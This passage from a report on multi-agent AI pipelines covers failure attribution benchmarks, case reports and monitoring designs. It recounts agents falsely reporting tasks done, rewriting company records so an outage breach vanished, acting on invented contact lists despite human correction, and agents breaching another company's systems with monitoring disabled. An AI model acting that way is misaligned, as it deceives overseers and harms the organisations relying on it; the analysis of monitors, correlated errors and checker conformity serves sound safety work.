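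Accuracy was higher when approximate answers counted. On the same runs, the method that reads everything at once picked a step within five of the correct one 43% of the time. All three methods also correctly identified which of Magentic-One's agents caused the most failures. A developer deciding which agent to improve could use that information even if many of the individual answers were wrong.

#### The best results of 2026

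The best step accuracy in the October comparison came from a method called EMFA, which Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) describe in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. It starts from the point where the failure became visible and works backwards:

1. It finds the step that gave the wrong answer, or the last step if the run never produced one.
2. It maps which steps used information from which earlier ones, and keeps only those that fed into the failure.
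3. It goes through these steps in order, marking where an error entered, where agents passed it on and where somebody corrected it.
4. It separately looks for loops in which agents kept trying the same thing without progress.
5. It chooses up to four suspects and asks a model whether correcting each one would have saved the run.

The table compares it with the earlier methods when none of them is given the right answer to the original question. CHIEF, previously the best method for finding the step, also builds a map of causes from the record.

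| Method | Agent, Magentic-One runs | Step, Magentic-One runs | Agent, shorter runs | Step, shorter runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| Whole record at once | 53.4% | 3.5% | 51.1% | 13.5% |
| Step by step | 32.8% | 8.8% | 26.0% | 15.3% |
| CHIEF | 72.4% | 29.3% | 68.8% | 45.6% |
| EMFA | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |

Step accuracy has improved a lot since 2025, but the latest gain is small, from 17 to 19 correct steps out of 58 on the Magentic-One runs. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) reports that another 2026 method, AgentLocate, found the right step in 23% to 38% of the shorter runs in one test with several models.

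Without tracing how errors spread, EMFA's step accuracy on the Magentic-One runs fell to 1.7%. Looking for loops mattered more on the shorter runs, where leaving it out reduced step accuracy from 50.0% to 33.3%.

EMFA got its best results with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Three newer open-weight models did worse, perhaps because Liao and colleagues developed their prompts with GPT-4o. They did not run EMFA on the strongest models of 2026, which might do considerably better.

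### Why the source is hard to find

Low accuracy can mean that a model reasons badly or that the question has no clear answer. The record may leave out the evidence, experts may disagree about which step was decisive, or no single step may have been decisive. A stronger model would not necessarily help in any of these cases.

#### Records that leave out the evidence

The Who&When records contain what agents wrote but not everything they read. If an agent gives a wrong date, it may have misread a document or received the wrong date from another agent, and its output can look the same either way. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined all 184 runs and found that in at least 21% of them, developers could not reliably identify the cause from the outputs alone.

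They then collected 220 failed runs with complete records, including the agents' inputs and instructions and the system's design. A model that could search the complete record named the right agent 66% of the time and the right step 30% of the time. With only the outputs, those figures fell to 54% and 17%. Inputs mattered most for finding the step, which is one reason to log them. But even with complete records the model missed about 70% of the steps, so missing evidence is only part of the difficulty.

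#### Steps that experts dispute

In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently reviewed 289 runs and marked every step they thought had contributed to a failure. They disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, two analysts blamed different steps because one expected the agents to start by searching the web, while the other thought it was fine to start by writing code. Both had read the record correctly but had different ideas of what a good run would have looked like.

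In and colleagues argue that tests with one right answer per run have made models look worse than they are. When they asked models for several attempts, the answers covered many of the experts' different views, and the models' reasons were similar to the experts'. The criticism is fair, but finding one of several acceptable steps is also an easier task, and a developer still has to decide which step to fix. In and colleagues suggest starting with the steps that all the experts marked.

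Some disagreements are more about responsibility than facts. Suppose one agent invents a figure and a second agent, whose job is to check figures, lets it through. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the first agent is at fault, because its mistake came earlier and correcting it would have saved the run. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, the checker is at fault, because the team could still have recovered until the check failed. A company should choose between the rules before it starts counting failures, because the choice affects whether it tries to improve the first agent or the checker. Scores from the two tests are not directly comparable, because the tests assign fault differently.

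#### Harm with no decisive step

Some failures have no faulty step. *The Ineliminable Anchor*, a 2026 paper on human judgment in autonomous systems, notes that accidents can arise from how components interact even when each works as designed.

At the building firm, holding back either payment of 9,000 would have prevented the breach, so both payments pass the test of whether the outcome would have changed. Under the earliest-error rule, the blame would fall on whichever agent paid first, although neither payment was a mistake given what the agent knew. The orchestrator is a better candidate, since it could have asked for a list of payments. But blaming it requires a judgement about what its job should have been, and nothing in the record shows that it broke an instruction.

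The opposite problem arises when two faults would each have caused the failure alone. For example, one agent might use the wrong exchange rate while another leaves out an invoice. Correcting only one of these faults still leaves a wrong total, so neither is decisive if everything else in the run stays the same, although both clearly matter. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by assuming that fixing the first mistake also makes the later steps correct. That gives nearly every failed run a decisive step, but it also overstates the effect of the earliest mistake.

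All of these tests also start with runs already known to have failed. The building firm's manager, by contrast, had no reason to investigate. Attribution can help to repair a pipeline once a failure has been detected, but detecting it requires some other method.

### What replaying a run can add

Most of the evidence about causes in these studies comes from people or models imagining what would have happened if a step had been different. The experts who labelled Who&When did this, as does EMFA in its last step. A developer with a copy of the system can test a suspect step by counterfactual replay, which means restarting the run just before that step, changing it and letting the agents continue.

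Chen and colleagues tested replay by having a model choose suspect steps from the complete record and then rerun the system to check them. Step accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, and agent accuracy barely changed, from 65.9% to 66.7%. When the model did not know the right answer to the original question, step accuracy rose only from 26.1% to 27.6%. One likely reason for the small gain is that replay can only confirm or reject the steps selected for testing.

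Agents also behave differently from one run to the next, so a single successful replay proves little. Suppose a failed run succeeds in 6 out of 20 attempts when restarted from step 12 with nothing changed, and in 15 out of 20 when step 12 is corrected. The correction has raised the success rate by about 45 percentage points, from 30% to 75%. Without the unchanged replays, a developer might have credited the correction with all 15 successes. If the developer had changed ten harmless steps, replaying the run once for each, there would be a 97% chance (1 − 0.7^10) that at least one replay succeeded and made its step look like the cause.

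Used this way, replay measures the effect of a correction instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. It can also handle some cases with no single decisive step. Correcting the exchange rate and the missing invoice separately and then together would show that the run needs both corrections. A developer can also leave the agents' mistakes in place and change the arrangement, for example by adding a reviewer or passing along a longer report. At the building firm, replaying the run with every payment listed in the final messages would show how often the orchestrator adds up the two sums without being asked. That would help to show whether the failure came from missing information or from no agent being responsible for adding the sums.

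All this takes many runs, and Liao and colleagues list the amount of computing required as a drawback of an earlier method based on repeated execution. Rerunning the agents also requires a safe copy of everything they touched. A developer can restore a folder of code to its earlier state, but not a website that has changed since, and should not resend real payments as a test.

Even with a perfect copy, somebody has to decide what the corrected action should be, and they can easily use knowledge that the agent never had. If a developer restarts the north agent with a note about the south agent's invoice, the north agent will probably hold the payment and the breach will disappear. That would show that the information mattered, but not that the north agent had made a mistake.

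## Case reports from agents working together

The failed runs in attribution tests mostly come from benchmark questions with known answers. A few organisations have also published accounts of agents that worked together for days or weeks on open-ended jobs. These agents kept memories from one day to the next, and people could interrupt them, so the accounts can show how a false belief carries over between days and persists despite human interruptions.

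### A contact list that never existed

In May 2025, a team of AI agents set out to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. They were part of the AI Village, a project in which the research group AI Digest gives agents from different companies a shared goal and lets the public watch. Each agent had its own computer, and all could post in a group chat open to visitors. By the end of May the team consisted of OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.

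AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes what happened when the agents needed guests:

1. o3 referred to a mailing list of 93 people, which it had made up.
2. It told Sonnet to look up the list. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file, and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93", after the title of the story.
3. All four agents spent four days trying to recover the contacts. Several people told them repeatedly that the file had never existed, but they kept searching.
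4. Opus tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox, and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the project's helpdesk. Sonnet did much the same and added three venues.
5. After four days, the agents accepted that there had never been a list.

Two facts could have ended the search on the first day. o3 had never collected any names, and Sonnet had made the file itself, with nothing in it, because o3 had mentioned a list. Each agent's history contained one of these facts. To o3, a file with the right name could look like confirmation. To Sonnet, o3's instruction was a reason to think that the names were somewhere. Anyone with both histories could have seen that the file and the list both went back to one message from o3. (This is a reconstruction from what the agents did, since AI Digest doesn't show what was in each context on each day.)

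Missing information can't explain why the agents kept searching, because visitors had posted the answer in the chat. Any of the agents could also have stopped looking. AI Digest attributes the continued search to o3 making things up more than the others did, and to the others taking its claims at face value and writing them into their memories. Four memories then agreed, although they all had the same source.

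The same team had at least one other false memory. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* quotes an administrator telling the agents that their sign-up form had lost no responses, and that one of them had probably hallucinated the loss before they all recorded it. According to the page's machine-written summary, Opus opened the form a few days later and found eight real responses. On 18 June, 23 people came to the event.

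#### How a guess becomes a memory

The way the agents stored memories probably made the problem worse. Kozobarich, who observed the Village from outside, describes the process in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. After 40 actions, an agent chooses what to add to its memory file. When the file gets too long, the agent summarises it and works from the summary. This process tends to preserve conclusions but lose the doubts and reasons behind them. An agent that reads "we have 93 contacts" cannot tell whether the number is a guess or something a colleague checked, unless the memory is also labelled with its source.

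Kozobarich reports that agents usually accept human corrections, but sometimes do not accept those that contradict their shared history. In one incident, agents hallucinated a document, spent a day searching for it and interpreted the humans' denials as gaslighting. They treated the logs of their own searches and discussions as evidence that the document had existed.

Agents can also spread a false belief outside the group. During a project on global poverty, the agents built a tool for checking whether people qualified for benefits and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite, probably automated rejection, which the agents recorded as "social proof" that the tool was useful. By the end of the campaign, they were telling other organisations that Heifer's teams were using the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

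### Helios Field Services, a simulated company

The Village agents had few fixed roles. The writer Rohit Krishnan wanted to know whether truthful agents in a company with clear roles could still produce a false official record. Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* describes the simulation he built in 2026 of a fictional company, Helios Field Services, and its customers. Five agents ran operations, finance, engineering, customer relations and compliance, and each could see and change different parts of the company's tickets, messages and billing records.

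The test began with an outage at an important customer, Clearwater Medical. Helios had a service-level agreement that set how quickly it would deal with such problems, and a clock in its records tracked the time. An outage that lasted past a set limit required a customer credit and a review. This one did, partly because of a decision to withhold an approval.

The decision disappeared from the record in stages. The finance controller wrote an entry about "release timing" that didn't mention the decision. The engineering lead read that entry and wrote one about the order of the release, which left out the hold. The operations lead read the engineering entry and changed the status of the work order to "monitoring", with a note about a handoff. By the sixth round, the company's account no longer included the cause. Its billing system showed the clock as stopped, so an auditor checking that system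 would not have known that Helios had broken its promise.

Each agent shortened the story to the part that concerned its own role, and the next agent started from the shorter version. The effect resembles the structural secrecy that Vaughan described at NASA. But in round 5, all five agents received evidence of what had really happened, and they still wrote five more reports without correcting the record. Krishnan suspects that they preferred the account they had already given and were reluctant to act outside their job descriptions. Adding pressure from the company's leadership made no difference.

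Krishnan concludes that the agents were aligned individually and went wrong only as a group. But the agents changed the company's records in a way that contradicted their own written reasons, which counts against his conclusion. He says he would call this misconduct in a human manager. So at least one agent did its own task badly.

A single agent kept the record accurate in the same scenario with the same random seeds. But it had no narrow role and no summaries from other agents to work from, so the comparison can't show which of these differences caused the failure.

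Krishnan also lists scenarios that he abandoned because the team behaved well. The agents were cautious when the scenario looked like a test of whether they would lie, kept to serious evidence when it was easy to see, and acted like a group editing one note when every role could read the same lasting memo. He regarded these results as faults in the test, but an operator could learn more from them than from the failure. The last result suggests that a shared memo might have kept the cause in the record, though he didn't test it as a remedy. Helios can't show how often such teams drift, because he kept changing the conditions until one did.

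### Six agents in a live laboratory

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) studied six agents that had real email accounts, lasting memories and wide control over their own virtual machines. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, 20 researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail. Many of the failures involved deliberate attacks, but some could also happen in a team whose members all cooperate.

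Several agents reported work as done when it wasn't. A researcher who was not the owner of an agent called Ash told it a secret by email, then asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it reset its local email program and reported that the secret was gone. The reset cut off Ash's own access to email, but the message was still in the mailbox on the provider's website, where Ash's owner saw it. Another time, when asked to monitor a file, Ash started two programs that would run forever and announced "Setup Complete!" An orchestrator that received either report would have had no reason to look further.

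The agents were also confused about whom they worked for and who was responsible for finishing tasks. They carried out most harmless-looking requests from strangers, and Ash gave one researcher a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. When a researcher told Ash and another agent, Flux, to reply to each other's messages, they continued for at least nine days. Nobody had made either agent responsible for ending the conversation. It used only about 60,000 tokens, but a more expensive task could have continued for the same reason.

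In one exchange, Flux read its own earlier messages and concluded that a second copy of itself was writing them. It began posting its source code so the two could compare. Ash worked out what was happening but did not intervene, and Flux recovered by itself after about six minutes. This looks like a bystander failing to help, but it happened only once, and nobody tested whether Ash would have acted if it had been the only other agent on the server.

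Two incidents with the Claude agents Doug and Mira show when a second agent's opinion is worth having. In one, a researcher emailed both agents, claiming to be their real owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. The agents rightly didn't believe him. To make sure, they messaged the Discord account, and whoever replied confirmed that it belonged to their owner. This proved nothing, because an impostor would have given the same answer. Mira called their agreement "good redundancy", but both agents had relied on the same check.

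In the other incident, a researcher separately asked Doug and Mira to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When their owner reminded them to deal with their email, both posted summaries of their recent work in a shared channel, and the summaries happened to mention the request. Doug saw that Mira had received the same one and warned her that it looked like an attempt to probe their systems. The two agreed to be more careful. Each agent had one request, just as each of the building firm's payment agents had one invoice, and the pattern became visible when the two requests appeared in the same place.

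Shapira and colleagues don't estimate how often any of this happens. They argue that one example is enough to prove that a weakness exists, and they did not record every failed attempt to produce one.

### Incidents and deployed systems

In 2026, OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems during a security evaluation, and at least one gave its peers' participation as a reason to continue. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, notes that OpenAI had deliberately turned off monitoring systems for the evaluation. A separate security tool raised an alert weeks before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), but the staff on call decided the evaluation could go on. OpenAI had meant the agents to work independently, so the incident is poor evidence about pipelines that divide a job among roles.

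The most detailed account of a large role-specialised pipeline comes from Cursor, a company that makes coding tools. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes how the company's engineers ran hundreds of agents on one project. At first the agents had equal status and claimed tasks through a shared file. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting for access to the file. A different way of sharing the file removed the waiting, but the agents still made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for hard problems or for making the whole product work.

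Cursor then gave the agents roles. Planners created tasks, workers completed them without tracking the rest of the project, and a judge decided after each cycle whether to continue. In nearly a week, the agents wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser. Fortune (2026) reported that the researchers answered "mostly yes" to the question of whether agents could keep such a project going.

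The agents with equal status avoided hard tasks, which fits the experiments on diffusion of responsibility. But Cursor changed several things at once, sells the product it was testing, and measured progress rather than safety. Its engineers dropped an integrator agent, meant to control quality and resolve conflicts, because it slowed the others down. That may have been right for a browser experiment, but we don't know what problems the integrator would have caught.

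*Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) classified problems that developers had reported with multi-agent software and found that 22.0% concerned the coordination and running of agents. In one, a subagent could not hand work back to the main agent. In another, a chain of agents stopped after the first. The study concludes that coordination is the main difficulty, but people are likely to report faults that they can see and that a software fix could solve. A pipeline that ran smoothly but paid an invoice it shouldn't have would rarely appear in such reports.

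In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026), one practitioner wrote that the biggest problems in multi-agent systems come from coordination, not individual tools. Others described agents misreading each other's messages and circular dependencies between tasks. These are brief survey comments with no record of the runs behind them. No company seems to have published a full account of a business pipeline in which every agent did its part but the combined result caused harm.

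### What the published cases leave out

A failure becomes public only if somebody notices it and then decides to publish it. The expected number of published cases is

*N* × *f* × *d* × *p*,

where *N* is the number of runs, *f* is the share that fail, *d* is the share of failures that someone detects and *p* is the share of those that someone publishes. Suppose a company has 10,000 runs a year, 1% fail, it detects a fifth of the failures and it publishes a tenth of those. The public hears about two cases. If the company halves its failure rate and begins to detect four-fifths of its failures, the public hears about four. The company now looks twice as bad, although it has half as many failures.

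Incident databases don't supply the missing numbers. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, shows a count of 12 for the OpenAI incident, but that is the number of articles and statements about one event. Neither the database nor the other public accounts record how many similar runs ended without trouble. The reported cases are also likely to be the conspicuous ones. Four agents searching for a list that didn't exist are easy to notice and fun to read about, while the building firm might never have discovered that it had paid the scaffolding company twice.

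One well-documented case can disprove a claim that something always works. The Village case shows that telling agents the truth may not stop them from acting on a false memory, and the Doug and Mira case shows that two agents can agree without having checked anything. Cases can also suggest experiments. Krishnan's simulation can rerun the same scenario, so someone could repeat the failed Helios run with a shared memo as the only change.

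To learn how often its pipeline fails, an operator has to examine runs that nobody has complained about. If it checks 300 runs chosen at random and finds no failures, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of runs fail. At a failure rate of 1%, all 300 runs would be clean only about 5% of the time (0.99^300). This estimate holds only if the checker sees enough of each run to recognise a failure.

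## Monitoring designs and the evidence for each

Where the operator puts a checker determines how much of a run it sees. At the building firm, a checker beside the north payment agent would see forty invoices, while one at the end of the pipeline might see a single reassuring sentence. The table compares six designs, which an operator can combine. A local monitor watches one agent or one handoff, a structured handoff makes agents fill in a form, and a joined trace merges all the agents' records into one.

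| Design | What it sees | When it acts | How independent it is | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local monitor | One agent or one handoff | At each action | Separate model or program, but the same limited information | That action |
| Structured handoff | The fields the builder chose | When work changes hands | The agent fills in the form and software checks it | An incomplete handoff |
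| End-to-end test | The final result and the original request | Before release | High if it reads records instead of agents' reports | The whole result |
| Monitor reading a joined trace | Every agent's record | During or after the run | Depends on which model reads it | Whatever the operator allows |
| Safety lead | The shared workspace | Mostly before the team finishes | Low, since it is usually a copy of its teammates | Any part, by changing it |
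| Human supervisor | Whatever the system displays | At checkpoints and alarms | High, unless agents write the summaries | Everything, given working controls |

### The split payment under each design

The building firm's first problem is timing. Its agents paid the invoices and then reported, so anyone reading the reports could only discover the breach after the money had gone. Suppose instead that the agents can only propose payments, and a separate program holds them in a queue until the checks are finished. The six designs would then handle the two invoices for 9,000 like this:

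| Design | What happens | Main evidence for the design |
|---|---|---|
| Local monitor | Passes both, because each is under 10,000 | Experiments, in which review was unreliable |
| Structured handoff | Puts the two amounts side by side, if the form asks for amounts | Guidance, and experiments on sharing information |
| End-to-end test | Adds up each supplier's payments and finds 18,000 | Guidance, and correlations within experiments |
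| Monitor reading a joined trace | Has both invoices, but must notice that they belong together | Guidance, and studies of failed runs |
| Safety lead | Asks both agents for their payments, if its duty covers the whole job | Experiments on Claude models |
| Human supervisor | Spots the total if both requests appear on one screen | Guidance, company reports and research on people |

The most direct evidence is on review and the safety lead, because Srinivasan and colleagues tried both in the same teams. A lead with a written safety specification worked most reliably, while no form of review worked reliably. Anderson argues more generally that techniques for monitoring single agents don't automatically extend to groups, so they can miss harm that arises across several agents.

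Much of the support for the other designs comes from official guidance. The Australian report by Reid and colleagues matches possible controls to each kind of failure and leaves the choice to the operator, who knows the stakes and the costs. IMDA, a Singapore government agency, published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 and revised it in May after hearing from more than 60 companies. The framework includes case studies showing that designs companies already run are workable. But the case studies don't compare the same system with and without a design, so they can't show how many failures the design prevents.

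In May, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, published broader joint guidance with partners from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's (2026) summary, it advises starting with low-risk tasks, expanding gradually, strictly limiting agents' privileges and monitoring them continuously. NIST, the US standards institute, may follow with more detailed guidance. Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025) reported that NIST planned sets of security controls for AI systems, including multi-agent ones. NIST has since renamed the project and says it will develop these controls.

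### What a handoff form has to contain

Reid and colleagues illustrate structured handoffs with an invented example in which a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes on an accurate but incomplete sentence, and the booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. If the chatbot has to fill in a form instead, the boxes for departure airport and cabin class are empty, so the booking agent stops and asks.

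Such a form is a schema, a list of named fields with the type of value that each can hold and a mark on the required ones. When an agent has filled it in, an ordinary program checks it and sends it back if a required field is empty. The program can also reject implausible numbers and save a copy to the log. The north agent's form for the scaffolding invoice might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Purpose |
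|---|---|---|
| Supplier code | S-417 | Matches the supplier across folders |
| Amount | 9,000 | Lets a program add up the total |
| Source | Invoice 2208, read directly | Points a checker to the evidence |
| Agent | North payment agent, run 31 | Identifies who proposed the payment |
| Condition | Sign-off if the supplier's total exceeds 10,000 | Keeps the rule with the payment |
| Condition checked against | North folder only | Shows what nobody has checked yet |

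The south agent's form has the same supplier code, so a program can add the two amounts and hold both payments.

This works because the builder chose the fields that the rule depends on. If the form had only recorded whether the agent had processed all its invoices and whether any supplier was over 10,000, both agents would have filled it in truthfully and the orchestrator would have drawn the same false conclusion. A form should therefore record the amounts, and an agent or program that has all of them should draw the conclusion. The last two fields state the rule's status directly, which kept agents from treating requirements as optional in the experiments by Sun and colleagues.

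A program can check that an amount is a number, but not that it matches the invoice. An agent that has to fill in every field may also invent a value, so the form should accept "unknown" and have it trigger a question. Reid and colleagues also advise logging what the receiving agent inferred. In the flight example, the chatbot's message does not contain the mistaken assumption about an executive.

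They rank structured handoffs among the most valuable technical measures, which goes somewhat beyond their evidence. They cite failure counts by Cemri and colleagues, which show how common coordination problems are but not whether structured handoffs solve them. They also cite Barrak's comparison of structured and simple pipelines, but its result probably reflects a difference in prompts. The hidden-profile experiments are better support because agents did far better when software or a fixed protocol brought out the facts they held, though a handoff form can do this only for facts it has a field for.

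### Labels, identities and duties

A provenance label records who made a file or claim and what evidence they based it on. In the AI Village, a label on the empty mailing list would have shown that Sonnet had created it without a source. Labels can also show that several agents agree only because they got their information from the same place, as the Village agents did.

Labels probably help more when software acts on them than when an agent has to interpret them. Cyber Sierra, a compliance company in the case studies published by IMDA, built agents that answer security questionnaires using past answers and company policies. Early versions gave wrong answers because they used expired documents, or old questionnaires based on them. The company recorded each document's version and expiry date, and had software select the current ones. Software should also write the labels where it can. If the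 program that opens an invoice also labels the amount as read directly, an agent can't give that label to an amount it guessed.

Logs are more useful when each agent has its own identity. If the firm's payment agents were two copies of one design sharing a bank login, the bank's records would not show which copy had proposed which payment. Reid and colleagues recommend giving every running copy an identity linked to a named person who is accountable for it. IMDA adds that the record should show whether an agent was acting independently or for a particular user, and that nobody should be able to delete the logs of failed runs. These measures would not have caught the breach, because every log entry would have been correct, but they would have made it easier to work out afterwards what had happened.

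A register of who holds which information and duty has a better chance of catching it. This is the directory from Wegner's theory, with a column for responsibility and another for authority:

| Requirement | Information needed | Who has all of it | Who must check it | Who can stop a payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the north invoices | North folder | North agent | North agent | North agent |
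| Pay the south invoices | South folder | South agent | South agent | South agent |
| Get sign-off above 10,000 per supplier | Both folders | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody for the combined total |

The rule for reading it is simple. If requirement *r* depends on the information *I*(*r*), and agent *a* can see *K*(*a*), then some agent or program must satisfy

*I*(*r*) ⊆ *K*(*a*)

and also have the duty to check *r* and the power to stop the work. For the sign-off rule, *I*(*r*) contains both folders and no agent can see more than one. Software could notice this before either agent opened an invoice.

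The register takes fairly little work to maintain because software already has a list of each agent's files and tools, and can update it whenever an agent opens a file or finishes its work. The first two columns are harder to fill in, because somebody has to list the requirements in the request and work out what each depends on. If they don't realise that the sign-off rule spans both folders, the register will look complete when it isn't. Official guidance covers parts of this idea, such as a central catalogue of agents and their permissions, and duties that the operator assigns in advance. The evidence for the whole idea is indirect, and comes mainly from the skill sheets that helped groups of people assemble radios and the agent profiles in LLMA-Mem.

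### Testing the whole result or reading the whole trace

An end-to-end test compares the finished work with the original request. At the building firm, it would take the proposed payments from the queue, group them by supplier and list every total above 10,000 that lacks a sign-off. It has to read the queue directly, because the orchestrator would wrongly report that no supplier was over the limit. Reid and colleagues recommend this kind of check because an agent usually verifies only its own part of the work. The sepsis experiments linked such testing to higher safety scores, but did not show that it caused them.

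An operator can also test the pipeline before using it. IMDA advises testing agents both individually and together. Reid and colleagues suggest introducing faults at the handoffs, such as a corrupted message or a missing subagent, to see whether the system keeps them from spreading or makes them worse. The building firm could put invoices from one supplier in both folders, a test that each payment agent would pass alone but the pipeline would fail.

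The test covers only what someone has written down, so it would not have caught the breach if the manager had forgotten to mention the sign-off rule. A program can add up payments, but some other work is hard to test. For example, only a qualified lawyer can say whether a contract is sound.

A monitor that reads a joined trace might find problems that nobody wrote a rule for. It has the information that was split between the payment agents, so it can add *x* and *y*, but it still has to notice the two invoices among all the others. Attribution methods often pick the wrong step even when the run is known to have failed, and a live monitor starts without that information. Its task is easier in one respect, though, because it can stop a run without finding the exact step at fault.

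Reading everything also takes time and money. A monitor that rereads the whole trace so far at ten evenly spaced points reads 5.5 times as much text as one that reads it once at the end. A single reading at the end is good enough if the agents' actions are still in a queue when the monitor finishes, but too late if the agents have already sent emails or paid bills.

#### Privacy and full visibility

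A joined trace brings together information that the operator may have had good reason to keep apart. Reid and colleagues advise giving each agent only the data it is allowed to pass on. They cite a study by Mireshghallah and colleagues in which models summarising meetings leaked private information about 40% of the time, despite explicit instructions to protect it. Encouraging agents to share everything could make this worse. In a Singapore trial described by IMDA, an agent filling in applications for social assistance often included irrelevant personal details, sometimes because it treated everything it had been given as required.

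Many checks need much less than the full trace. To find the breach, a monitor needs each payment's supplier code and amount, but no names, addresses or bank details. The payroll agent at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company in the same collection of case studies, similarly sees only reference codes for employees, while protected hardware holds their salaries and bank details. Before each run, the head of human resources sets a ceiling on the combined bank transfer, and the hardware blocks anything above it. The agent cannot override this end-to-end check, but a check on the total would not detect two employees receiving each other's salaries.

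A narrow view is enough to check rules written in advance, but catching unexpected problems requires a wider one. An operator could therefore run the narrow checks on every payment and let an authorised reviewer open the full trace after an alarm or for a random sample of runs.

### Why a second checker may add little

Suppose that each of two monitors misses a share *p* of faults. If their misses are independent, they both miss *p*² of them. If the misses have a correlation of *ρ*, they both miss

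*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

This follows from the definition of correlation. For two yes-or-no events that each have probability *p*, the correlation *ρ* is (*P*(both) − *p*²) / (*p*(1 − *p*)). If each monitor misses 10% of faults, 1% of faults get past both when the monitors are independent and 5.5% when *ρ* is 0.5. The second monitor therefore catches 90% of the faults the first one missed in the independent case and 45% in the correlated case.

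A correlation of 0.5 is not an extreme assumption. In the medication experiment described earlier, single nurses missed 34% of errors and pairs missed 22%. If each nurse in a pair was as good as a nurse working alone, *ρ* was about 0.47. (Some of this may reflect nurses trying less hard when they had a partner.)

The extra monitor also raises false alarms. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 payments are bad, and each monitor catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly stops 2% of the good ones. One monitor catches 90 bad payments and stops 198 good ones. If the two monitors' mistakes of each kind have a correlation of 0.5, adding the second catches four or five more bad payments and stops about 97 more good ones. That may be worthwhile for large payments, but somebody has to review every payment that is stopped.

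#### Models that make the same mistakes

Language models share many wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On Helm, which had 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, which had 349 models, the average rate was 42%, compared with about 13% at random. Reid and colleagues mistakenly apply the 60% figure to all of the more than 350 models.

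These percentages leave out how often two models are wrong on the same question, so they are not values of *ρ*. They still matter for a reviewer that works out its own answer and approves any answer that matches it. Suppose the reviewer is also wrong on half of the questions that the first agent got wrong. If their wrong answers match 60% of the time, the reviewer approves 30% of the first agent's errors. If their wrong answers matched only by chance, with four options per question, it would approve about 17%.

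Kim and colleagues tested this kind of reviewer by using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. The reviewers gave too much credit to models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they marked shared mistakes as correct. They gave too little credit to stronger models, whose correct answers they sometimes rejected. Multiple-choice questions may exaggerate how often models make the same mistakes, since a tempting wrong option can mislead unrelated models. Checking a long piece of work is also a different task from marking multiple-choice answers.

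People often suggest using different models as checkers, and Anderson says a monitor should always be a different model from the agents it watches, ideally from a different family. This probably helps, but perhaps not much. On Helm, after accounting for accuracy, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a company added about 7 points and sharing a base architecture added about 8. More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, so an operator who picks the best model from each of two companies may get less diversity than expected. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, by Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), also reports that mistakes become more similar as models improve.

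Giving monitors different information can matter more than using different models. Two monitors that read only the north folder will always miss the breach, even if different companies made them, but a single monitor that reads the payment queue can find it.

#### Checkers that follow each other

Even if two monitors would make different mistakes on their own, the second may adopt the first one's verdict. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Weng and colleagues that found substantial conformity in several leading models, and one by Zhu and colleagues that found a strong link between a model's confidence in its first answer and how far it later conforms. Experiments by Shehata and Li showed that models differ widely in how much they conform, so an operator needs to test the model it plans to use.

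The easiest remedy is to give the second monitor the original request and the records, and have it reach a verdict before it sees any other monitor's. Operators can also vary the order in which agents contribute, shorten the history each agent reads, or ask agents to reconsider their answers. Adding an agent to argue the opposite is riskier, because doing so improved one model's results on hidden-profile tasks but made another's much worse.

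Separate verdicts are not independent if they rely on the same evidence. The agents Doug and Mira both trusted an account that an impostor could have controlled. For the payment queue, one check could add up the invoices and the other compare the total with the bank's records.

### Putting one agent in charge

Appointing a safety lead makes one agent responsible for safety, but creates a single point of failure. If the lead misunderstands the sign-off rule, the rest of the team may stop looking for problems. The lead is also usually a copy of the agents it oversees, so it may make the same mistakes.

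The lead agent's power is another difficulty. In the experiments, it could change any file, so it could introduce a fault and then approve its own work. Reid and colleagues point out that human organisations separate these duties so that nobody can both start and approve an important action. Letting one agent change any file also conflicts with official advice on least privilege, which is to give an agent only the access its task requires.

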